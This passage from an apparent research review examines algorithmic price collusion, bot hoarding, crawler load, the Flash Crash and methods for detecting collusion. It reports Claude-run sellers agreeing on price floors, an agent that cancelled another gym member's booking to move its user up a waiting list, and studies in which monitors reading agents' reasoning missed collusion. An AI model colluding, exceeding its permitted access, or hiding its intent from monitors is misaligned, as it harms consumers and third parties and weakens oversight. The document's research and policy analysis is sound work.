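The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences had together raised room prices. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, wrote that buying the same service as a competitor was not enough to support this claim, even if prices then rose. The licences did not stop any hotel from competing, and hotels could reject the recommended prices. The hotels had also started using the software at different times over about ten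 years. Above all, the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to set another's prices.

The Atlantic City guests alleged that the casino-hotels sent Cendyn current, confidential data on prices and occupancy, and that the software processed each hotel's data along with its rivals' to recommend rates. They also alleged that the hotels had for years kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, then stopped. A casino that prices out gamblers loses gambling revenue, so it has less reason to raise room rates unless it expects its rivals to raise theirs too. The Third Circuit held that the allegations, if true, could support a finding of conspiracy.

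Both complaints repeated Cendyn's statement that clients accept its recommendations about 90% of the time. That figure was not enough for the Las Vegas case to succeed, because a hotel might accept good advice that does not use its rivals' confidential information.

Lawyers disagree about how much the rulings conflict. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* calls them a split, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve. Holland & Knight (2026) instead see an emerging consensus that a case can proceed if it alleges that competitors pooled confidential data, and will fail otherwise. Holland & Knight's reading seems better, since the Ninth Circuit never had to decide a claim involving pooled data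 or an agreement among the competitors themselves.

Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) notes that the court revived the case against the Atlantic City hotels without deciding how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law.

### How the RealPage case ended

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords. It accused the landlords of sharing confidential data through RealPage's software and using it to align their rents. It also described meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

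RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The main terms appear in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

| Part of the software | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using other owners' confidential data, with narrow exceptions |
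| Training its models | Use other owners' data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local detail | Keep models trained on confidential data from identifying effects in areas smaller than a state |
| Limits on daily changes | Let rents fall by as large a percentage as they can rise |
| Automatic acceptance | Make each landlord set its own limits |

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend this by up to 18 months. The age limit on data makes collusion harder because a lease signed more than a year ago reveals little about whether a rival is discounting today. When landlords can't detect each other's discounts, each has more reason to offer them, as in the theory of hidden price cuts.

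RealPage's software can still use rents that landlords advertise publicly. This gap is significant because the German fuel stations raised their margins in a market where every price was public, so a ban on pooling confidential data would probably have changed little there.

Renters brought their own case against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 for an apartment in a building licensed to use the software. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. The payments are weak evidence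 that the software raised rents, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

Landlords settled with governments too. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using software of this kind. A Justice Department *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against another landlord, Willow Bridge, would prohibit it from agreeing with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing program. Willow Bridge could still choose a program on its own if the program met the conditions that RealPage accepted.

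### New state laws

Some American lawmakers have legislated without waiting for the courts. Fortune (2025) reported that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle had passed their own bans.

California's law, AB 325, applies to every industry. It covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that takes in competitors' data, confidential or not. Firms may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and they may not coerce another business into adopting the prices it produces. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. It does not make high prices illegal in themselves, and a firm that built its own pricing agent and did not share it would fall outside these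 provisions.

PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes one of the first cases under AB 325, a lawsuit filed in June against Walmart, BP, 7-Eleven and other companies that together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The drivers who sued allege that software from Kalibrate used the stations' confidential data to raise petrol prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon. They also say that each extra cent costs California drivers $134 million a year. Multiplying the two figures would overstate the alleged harm, since 22 cents is a maximum and the companies do not sell all of the state's fuel. No court has tested these claims, but the case could eventually reveal which stations used which software and when, which the German researchers had to guess.

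### The UK, the EU and the OECD

The CMA distinguishes four ways pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. Firms can agree to collude and let software carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. They can exchange information through a shared hub. They can each use software that reacts predictably, for example by following a leader and punishing price cuts. Finally, advanced AI systems can learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

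UK law clearly prohibits the first, and prohibits the second when confidential information passes through the hub. A software company can be liable along with its customers. The other two are harder to prosecute because the ban on cartels requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", meaning some form of knowing cooperation. But the CMA can open a market investigation and order changes without showing that the firms reached any understanding, which suits tacit collusion between agents better than searching for a guilty party.

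The CMA already advises firms on language models. It suggests that they test how a pricing system responds to different wordings of its instructions, and that they explicitly tell the system not to collude. The first suggestion is well supported, because Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially with a few sentences that never mentioned collusion. For the same reason, a firm cannot assume that telling the system not to collude would be enough.

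Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its algorithm, because the algorithm, much like an employee, acts under the firm's control. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system shared by travel agencies had told them that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

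The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed algorithmic collusion in 2017 and 2023. According to Clark and Ershov, the OECD's first report and reports by national authorities agree that existing law can deal with firms that explicitly collude through software. But in most countries, a firm that adopts a pricing algorithm on its own commits no offence, even if prices rise as a result.

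### Who is liable for an agent's price?

Language-model agents can write to a rival and suggest a price, which older pricing software could not do. Anthropic's Claude sellers did so when they had a private channel. Under the Commission's approach, a firm whose agent proposed a $50 price floor would be treated much as if its sales manager had proposed it. The American cases concern people who chose to use a particular program, so they leave open whether two agents can make an agreement that their principals never knew about.

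Rivals may also run their agents on the same commercial model. By the reasoning in the Las Vegas case, two shops that separately subscribe to one chatbot have not fixed prices, even if it gives both the same advice. Their legal position would change if the developer let one shop's confidential sales data influence the other's prices.

Supporters of wider liability think this allows too much harm. The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), urged the full court to rehear the Las Vegas case. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026) argues that firms should not be able to use an algorithm to do what would be illegal for their executives. Some economists would go further and prohibit particular pricing rules, such as one that punishes price cuts. Clark and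 Ershov explain that this may now be practical because an algorithm's rule is written in code, which an investigator can read or test. This is true of the Amazon sellers' reset rules but much less true of a language model, because nobody wrote down its pricing rule.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms that had broken competition law could have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute. It also suggested extending liability to the algorithms' suppliers. A small shop that rents its pricing agent and cannot inspect it would struggle to prove this, so the burden makes more sense for the vendor.

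The main argument against wider liability is that the same software can help customers. The CMA notes that automated pricing can lower firms' costs and make it easier for new ones to enter a market. The Third Circuit allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed but cited research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker showing that better forecasts can make collusion less stable, because a firm can use them to see when undercutting would be most profitable. A broad ban could also prohibit innocent behaviour. A shop that quickly matches a rival's discount is competing, but its price changes may look like punishment for the rival's price cut.

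One compromise would be to reserve damages and fines for firms that share confidential data or communicate about prices, and to use orders like those available to the CMA where agents have reached high prices without doing either. An authority could then order a firm to change its agent's instructions or slow the agent's reactions without first finding that the firm had joined a cartel. Shoppers would get no refund for the months before the order, and the authority would still have to show that prices were too high. Assad and colleagues needed years of data from one of the most transparent retail markets in the world to do that.

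## Reports of hoarding, overload and trading crashes

Hoarding, overload and trading crashes have left a longer public record than collusion, because people notice at once when a concert sells out in seconds or a website stops loading, but can overpay for years without knowing it. Most of that record concerns simple bots, crawlers that collect text, and trading programs that follow fixed rules. Cases involving language-model agents are more recent and harder to confirm.

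### Bots that buy tickets and tables

A ticket bot watches a sale, fills in the purchase form faster than a person can, and pays, none of which requires a language model. Its owner then resells the seats at a higher price. ChinaTechNews' *How ticket bots are changing concert and train ticket sales* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, describes the same problem with train reservations.

In January 2021, the US government brought its first cases under the BOTS Act, a 2016 law against evading limits on ticket purchases. It accused three New York ticket brokers of using automated software to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The brokers had allegedly opened hundreds of accounts, some in the names of invented people, to get around the seller's limit on tickets per customer. Fans had to pay the resale price or stay at home. The brokers settled for $31 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7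 million, because they could not afford the rest.

Bots can also overload a sale while they compete for seats. When Ticketmaster opened an advance sale for Taylor Swift's tour in November 2022, its systems received 3.5 billion requests, four times the previous record. Many fans waited for hours or lost the tickets in their baskets, and the company cancelled the later public sale. Ticketmaster blamed both bots and the many uninvited fans. The total does not show how many requests each group sent, and Ticketmaster had an interest in blaming bots because politicians were criticising its preparations.

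Resellers also collected free reservations at popular restaurants, sometimes with bots, and sold them online. If a reseller found no buyer, the table could stay empty. New York State responded with a law, in force since February 2025, that prohibits websites from selling reservations without the restaurant's consent.

Bots are only part of the reason fans miss out. If 600,000 people want 60,000 seats, nine in ten will go without even if there are no bots. ChinaTechNews notes that limited supply and resale markups remained barriers even after governments and sellers acted against bots. Bots change who gets the seats and who collects the difference between the official price and what fans would pay.

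### How a denial-of-inventory attack works

Unlike a ticket bot's owner, who has to pay for the seats, the attacker in a denial-of-inventory attack keeps goods from other customers without buying them. A program puts an item in a basket or starts a booking, and the website holds the item to give the customer time to pay. The program lets the free hold expire without paying, then reserves the item again.

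Suppose the headphone shop described earlier holds each of its 300 sale pairs for ten minutes. Keeping them all unavailable takes 30 new holds a minute, or one every two seconds. That is far too little traffic to slow the website, so a monitor that checks only for overload would miss it. To the shop, the product would appear to have sold out with almost no sales.

Shops that set stock aside only when a customer pays are not vulnerable, because items in a basket remain available to other customers. Airlines and theatres are more exposed, since they cannot let two people pay for the same seat. The attacker may be a rival, an extortionist or a reseller who advertises the held item elsewhere at a higher price and buys it only after finding a customer.

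Shopping agents could accidentally produce the same result by holding pairs while they compare offers, as in the earlier Black Friday example, and the shop would then have no attacker to find.

### An agent that jumped a waiting list

No well-documented case of a language-model agent hoarding a shop's stock seems to be public yet. This is weak evidence that such hoarding doesn't happen, because a shop would struggle to recognise it. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, included no verified identity. A shop that finds a hundred abandoned baskets may therefore be unable to tell whether people, bots or agents filled them.

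TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* describes the nearest case. An Australian named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an agent to get him into a popular gym class in August 2026. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, and used Anthropic's Claude. It found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes well before booking opened to other members.

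Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tested whether the system would let it cancel other people's reservations by trying it on the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved up to third. He asked the agent to restore the other person's place, but it replied that it could not.

The person who lost the place had no obvious way to find out why. The case came to light because Andrew spoke about it, and the account relies on him and on the agent's messages. The agent took places that the rules reserved for others, because the software failed to enforce those rules. This differs from the free holds described in theory, where an agent takes many places because booking costs nothing. A repaired booking system would have stopped this agent, but it would not stop one from reserving five classes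 through the ordinary page and cancelling four.

### eBay's rule and other bans

Some large sites have acted without waiting for such cases. eBay changed its user agreement, effective February 20, 2026. According to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, which compares the two versions, the old agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access without eBay's express permission. The new one adds that these means include buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that "attempts to place orders without human review".

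The change therefore mainly clarified an existing ban. An agent that asks its user to approve each order is still an automated means of access, so it too appears to need permission. CX Network reports that eBay said its rules help it protect buyers and sellers and apply usage limits. In December 2025, eBay had also added instructions to its shopping-cart pages telling every automated agent except Google's shopping bot to stay away. Such instructions have no effect on programs that ignore them.

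Enforcement can also catch people who have done no harm. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026) describes how Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying an AI assistant called Instinct in October when it posted more than 20 listings to his eBay account in quick succession. eBay mistook the rapid activity for a hacker's, removed the listings and locked him out. The assistant was selling on his behalf, so it kept nothing from other buyers.

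*No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that United Airlines introduced terms in November 2026 that prohibit AI agents from making or changing bookings. The terms let the airline cancel such a ticket without notice, even if a passenger supervised the purchase. Amazon also blocks outside shopping agents.

These bans are not evidence that agents have been hoarding seats or goods. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that United objects to agents handling customers' payment details and other personal information. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, suspects a commercial motive, because agents ignore advertisements and decline extras. In 2025, United took $4.8 billion in seat, baggage and similar fees and made an operating profit of $4.7 billion. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how much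 United depends on the fees, since some of the money covers the cost of providing the extras. Still, an airline could well want to keep agents out even if they never held a seat they didn't need.

### Counting crawlers and agents

Most figures on automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against it, such as Cloudflare, DataDome, HUMAN Security and Imperva. They count requests to their own customers' websites, which are not a random sample of the web, and alarming numbers help them sell their products. They also count different things under similar names.

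A crawler collects pages in bulk, usually to train a model or build a search index, and never buys anything, whereas an agent visits a site to do something for a particular user. The figures in the table come from Tunguz; Pogorelec (2026), *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*; and Rijo (2026), *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*.

| Company | What it counted | Result |
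|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages from any automated program | 60.6% of all such requests in August 2026 |
| DataDome | "AI agent traffic", including crawlers | Nearly 25 billion requests from July to September 2026 |
| DataDome | Browsers that an AI agent operates | 58.2 million requests in September 2026 |
| HUMAN Security | Agents that act for a user | Eight times as many requests in October 2026 as in August |

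Most of the 25 billion requests in DataDome's first figure did not come from agents in the sense used here. Two Meta crawlers sent half of them. Browsers operated by agents sent 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7% of an average month's total. Meta's Muse, the agent behind most agent orders in late November, sent 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability. That is an average of about 28 a second across all the websites DataDome protects, so Muse could hardly have overloaded a large shop unless many of its users wanted the same product at the same moment.

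Growth rates can mislead in the same way. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that agent traffic grew by more than 7,800% in 2025, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) points out that agents remained a tiny share of the total. Training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to Fortune.

The same agent's measured share of requests can differ widely between companies' networks. HUMAN put Muse at 72% of daily agent requests in an early September count, while DataDome put it at 33% for the whole month. The periods differed, and DataDome detected Muse only on the last nine days of the month. By October, Muse's share in HUMAN's data was 59%, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of agent requests.

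Bots' share of requests is also a poor measure of how many people use bots or how much strain bots cause, since a crawler might fetch thousands of pages in the time a person opens five. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that a panel of specialists had similar doubts about Cloudflare's announcement in June that bots had overtaken people.

Agents add load to sites mainly by browsing. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and only 1.9% reached a checkout, although checkout requests had roughly doubled in a month. Scrapers that copy prices add load in the same way on a larger scale. *Most-targeted travel sites face stolen-card tests at 17.6% rate, HUMAN finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that scraping makes up almost 48% of traffic to travel listings. A hotel has to answer all those requests, though most will never lead to a booking.

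### Wikipedia's crawlers

Website operators' own accounts are more useful than traffic totals because they describe how the requests affected the service. One of the most detailed is *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), by staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. It describes rapidly growing demand for the foundation's 144 million images, videos and other files. *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (The Star, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download such files had risen by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots collecting material for AI.

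A crawler's request typically costs Wikimedia more to serve than a reader's. People tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikimedia stores copies in data centres around the world and can serve them cheaply. Crawlers also request obscure pages that no nearby centre has stored, and those requests go to the main data centre. In slides from July 2025, Wikimedia reported that bots made up 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

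This extra load from crawlers left less spare capacity for surges in human traffic. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received 2.8 million views in a day, and many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Mueller and colleagues report that some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation, which depends on donations, has to pay for the additional capacity.

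### GitHub's outages

Language-model agents played a larger part at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and test code. Its many customers share its capacity and increasingly use it through agents. In October 2025 the company started a plan to increase capacity tenfold. After two serious incidents in April 2026, GitHub (2026) explained that by February it had needed to design for 30 times its existing scale, mainly because software development by agents had grown rapidly since December.

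GitHub had several service failures during this growth. In December 2025, a surge of requests, mostly to search pages, degraded the service for visitors who were not logged in, according to GitHub's report for that month. GitHub attributed its instability in early 2026, including major outages on February 2, February 9 and March 5, mainly to rapidly growing load and to systems so closely linked that a fault in one spread to others.

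But rising demand was rarely the immediate trigger. Load contributed directly to only two of the nine incidents explained in GitHub's report for May 2026. On May 4, engineers were reorganising a large database table as traffic climbed towards its weekly peak. Together, the work and the traffic used up the database's connections, and at worst 1.3% of requests failed. The next day, a routine expansion of computing capacity hit an internal limit, and about 13.5% of the affected jobs failed. The other incidents had causes such as a wrong network setting, an identification number that had grown too large for its field, and a fault at an outside supplier of AI models. In one of the worst, an automated system mistakenly suspended an account that GitHub needed, so no new automated jobs could start for an hour and a half.

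GitHub has reasons to emphasise demand, since it sells a coding agent and rapid growth is a more flattering explanation than faulty maintenance. But it also lists its own mistakes, which makes its reports more credible. The reports suggest that agents caused harm indirectly, by forcing the company to rebuild its systems quickly while using up the spare capacity that would have absorbed an error. GitHub more than doubled its effective capacity in the four months to May, but still had five incidents in August, according to its report for that month.

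The agents were doing the work their users had asked for. No attacker was involved, and there is no sign that the agents were competing through their requests, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Trading programs can damage a market by withdrawing or selling at the same time, even if no computer is overloaded. The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Staff of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). None of the programs it describes used a language model.

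Share prices had already fallen by about 4% that day. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, blames worsening economic news from Europe for the nervous mood and says that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on its shares. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

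The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The official report gives the following sequence in New York time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program started selling. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. |
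| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders started selling the contracts they had bought. The E-mini fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. |
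| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price started to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares kept falling because the firms that normally offered to buy them had paused their software or withdrawn. |

The volume rule made the fall worse. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, even with no new investors to buy them. In a similar sale within the previous 12 months, the same company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts because it had also considered price and time. On May 6, the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

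Some shares of well-known companies sold for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. Firms that trade continuously often leave offers in place at extreme prices that they never expect anyone to accept. When the serious offers disappeared, automatic orders were filled at those prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash, but an investor whose shares had sold at half their earlier price had to accept the loss.

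### The dispute over the cause

The crash was visible as it happened, but regulators needed almost five months and detailed trading records to explain it. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Others thought the official report put too much weight on the mutual fund company's sale.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and that more than half of the selling happened while the price was recovering. The timing is a good reason not to blame the sale alone. The volume figure is a weaker argument, because much of the volume came from fast traders exchanging the same contracts, which did not increase the number of investors willing to hold them.

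Another explanation is delayed price data. ForexLive (2010) reports that, for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late. The E-mini had started its steep fall about three minutes earlier, so the delays cannot have started the crash, but they could have deepened it, since a trading firm that doubts its price data has good reason to switch off its software.

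In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his plea did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash. He had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His orders may have made an already unsettled market more fragile, in which case a deliberate manipulator and a careless but lawful seller both contributed.

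The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written, so investigators could find the 9% rule and work out its effect. A language-model trader may have no such rule to inspect. Exchange records show which account placed an order, but not necessarily which model chose it. If many traders' agents shared a model and all stopped buying after the same bad news, regulators might need to ask each firm what software it used before they could separate the effect of the model from that of the news.

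## Tests of ways to detect and stop collusion

An authority looking for collusion can examine market prices, a seller's records, an agent's messages and reasoning, or activity inside the model. Anyone can collect public prices, and a regulator can demand a seller's records, but often only the developer can look inside a commercial model.

### Screening prices

A price screen requires little more than a record of each seller's prices over time. One common warning sign is unusually steady prices. In the earlier headphone market, competing sellers raise their price by about 67 cents when the wholesale cost rises by a dollar, but a perfect cartel raises it by only 50 cents, so cartel prices vary less as costs change. Another sign is that sellers change their prices together. A third is a lasting rise in prices or margins after sellers start using pricing software, which Assad and colleagues looked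 for at German fuel stations.

A cost increase that affects every seller can produce the same pattern as collusion. Suppose the two headphone sellers each pay $10 a pair and charge the competitive price of $40. One week both raise their price to $50 and keep it there. They may have started to collude, or their supplier may have raised the wholesale price to $25, which would make $50 the new competitive price.

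| | Before | Collusion at $50 | Cost rise, no collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale cost | $10 | $10 | $25 |
| Price | $40 | $50 | $50 |
| Daily sales per seller | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Daily profit per seller | $1,800 | $2,000 | $1,250 |

A screen would flag a matched price rise followed by steady prices whether the sellers had colluded or their wholesale costs had gone up. If the sellers had installed new pricing agents that week, it would also flag a change in pricing after adoption. Sales figures wouldn't help, because they are identical in both cases. An authority could tell the cases apart by checking the sellers' wholesale invoices. Without invoices, it could look at shops that buy from the same supplier but don't use pricing agents. If those shops also raised their prices, the cost rise is the likelier explanation.

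Shared knowledge of demand also leads to correlated prices. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because they all know that more people need rooms then. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), who give this example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a screen for collusion in a simulated market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. The screen is an ordinary program that watches for four signals: the firms changing output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying almost equal for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The last two signals can reveal firms that divide a market between them, which a screen that looked only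 for matched moves would miss.

The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that the screen would miss some collusion early on. They measured how the market changed when the screen triggered penalties, rather than how often its alarms were correct. They warn that firms could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

### Auditing a seller's records for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that needs records from only one seller. A competing seller earns as much as it can in the market it faces, while a colluding seller passes up profit it could earn by undercutting. The test measures this lost profit, called the seller's regret.

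For every price the seller used, the auditor asks whether a different price would have earned more in the same rounds:

regret = highest achievable average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)

The auditor can choose a different replacement for each price. This is the strict standard that "no-swap-regret" algorithms meet, and the paper calls it calibrated regret. In the headphone market, a seller that charges the monopoly price of $55 when its rival does the same earns $2,025 a day but could have earned $2,278 by charging $44. Its regret is $253 a day, so it fails. A seller that charges $40 when its rival also charges $40 has no regret and passes.

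Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the auditor should examine each price separately. One of two sellers can tell which customers would pay at most 50 cents for either product. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so a simpler audit would pass it. But the seller could have earned more by keeping the 30-cent price and cutting the 66-cent price to 60 cents, and the stricter audit detects this.

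The main practical difficulty is estimating how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the 2024 audit requires the seller to have some chance of charging each possible price in every round. If a seller charges $44 on about one day in a hundred, chosen at random, the auditor can weight sales on those days by 100 to estimate average sales at $44.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement because a seller might never want to charge some prices. For a price that the seller never used, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. Missing data therefore counts against the seller, which must show that its regret would be low even under this assumption.

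The audit still needs a lot of data. According to Hartline and colleagues, it suits online markets with frequent transactions, so a shop that changes its prices once a week would probably take too long to collect enough. The audit is also harder to apply to language-model agents because they usually output one price, not a probability for every price. An auditor could estimate the probabilities from the prices an agent charged over a period, but only if those probabilities change slowly.

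### What passing a regret audit proves

A seller that passes the audit behaved, during the period examined, as a competitive seller with some plausible cost would have. If every seller passes at its true cost, none could have gained by replacing its prices with others, so they cannot have kept prices above the competitive level throughout the period. In the earlier case, where a seller with random prices leads a learning rival to charge high prices, the learning rival passes and the seller manipulating it fails.

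However, the auditor may not know the seller's true cost. A headphone seller that pays $32.50 a pair would charge $55 even under competition, so a cartel that charges $55 but pays only $10 passes if the auditor accepts any cost up to $32.50. If the auditor accepts costs only up to $20, the cartel's regret is at least $78 a day. In the 2025 paper, Q-learning sellers with high prices similarly failed when the auditor had a precise estimate of their costs and passed when the accepted range extended far above the true cost. Software vendors could help by logging the cost each client enters.

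The audit result also applies to only one run of the algorithm. If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm and gets the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit based only on observed data can judge the algorithm itself.

Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, because a seller can pass up profit through incompetence. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm has little reason to use a bad one. This argument is weaker for language models. Lee's Gemini sellers that stayed at $3.00 would have failed the audit, but they may just have priced badly. Failing could still be a useful warning to both a regulator and the firm losing money.

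### Running the agent against test rivals

An authority could instead put a pricing agent in a simulated market and observe how it responds to different rivals. The simulation's demand formula and costs are known, so the authority can calculate the competitive price exactly. It can also apply the forced-price-cut test described earlier.

An agent that passes a test has competed against the rivals in that test, under its conditions. Tran and Yu found that an agent's behaviour can depend on its partner, so it might still collude with a rival the tester didn't include. Hartline, Long and Zhang point out that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a pricing algorithm might face. They add that a firm could hide collusive behaviour from the tester, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognise emissions tests. Their audit avoids this problem by using records from the real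 market.

### Reading messages and stated reasoning

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning before choosing a price, and some exchange messages. When sellers run by Anthropic's Claude agreed on price floors in a private channel, anyone who read the messages could have seen the agreement, which is also what courts look for in cartel cases. But agents could hide signals in ordinary text or in the prices themselves.

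Stated reasoning is harder to rely on. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models to see whether colluding agents accurately explain their pricing. Two or three copies of a model competed for 300 rounds in the market that Fish and colleagues used. For the two-seller runs, a separate language model listed every causal claim in an agent's reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price affected its own sales. Lee and Park then scored how well these claims matched the statistical relationships in the agent's prices, sales and profits, with 1 meaning a complete match.

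| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Accuracy of reasoning, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 |

Across all nine models, there was no significant relationship between how accurately a model described what influenced its prices and how much it colluded. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account and still earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and was among the least accurate. Qwen-2.5 32B was about as inaccurate as Sonnet but priced so badly that it earned less than a competitive seller would have.

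A regulator therefore can't find collusion by looking for agents whose reasoning is inaccurate. But Lee and Park also compared each agent's stated intentions with its pricing and found the closest match in the collusive Claude models. When the Claude agents wrote about cooperating, they priced cooperatively, so someone reading their reasoning could have noticed the collusion. The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion is therefore too strong. The study measured how accurate the reasoning was, not how often a reader would have caught a colluding agent. It does support the weaker conclusion that reading the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

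*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports a more direct test using a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers identified moments in earlier runs that had sharply raised or lowered later profits, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of moment. They then steered new agents by adding this difference to their internal activity or subtracting it. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding.

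Steering moved the collusion index from 0.01 to 0.78, but the reader's estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven models acting as readers did no better, which shows that a reader can miss a very large change in pricing. The reasoning was sometimes informative, since telling agents outright to collude did change how collusive it looked. Steering is an artificial intervention, and ordinary agents may show a closer link between reasoning and prices.

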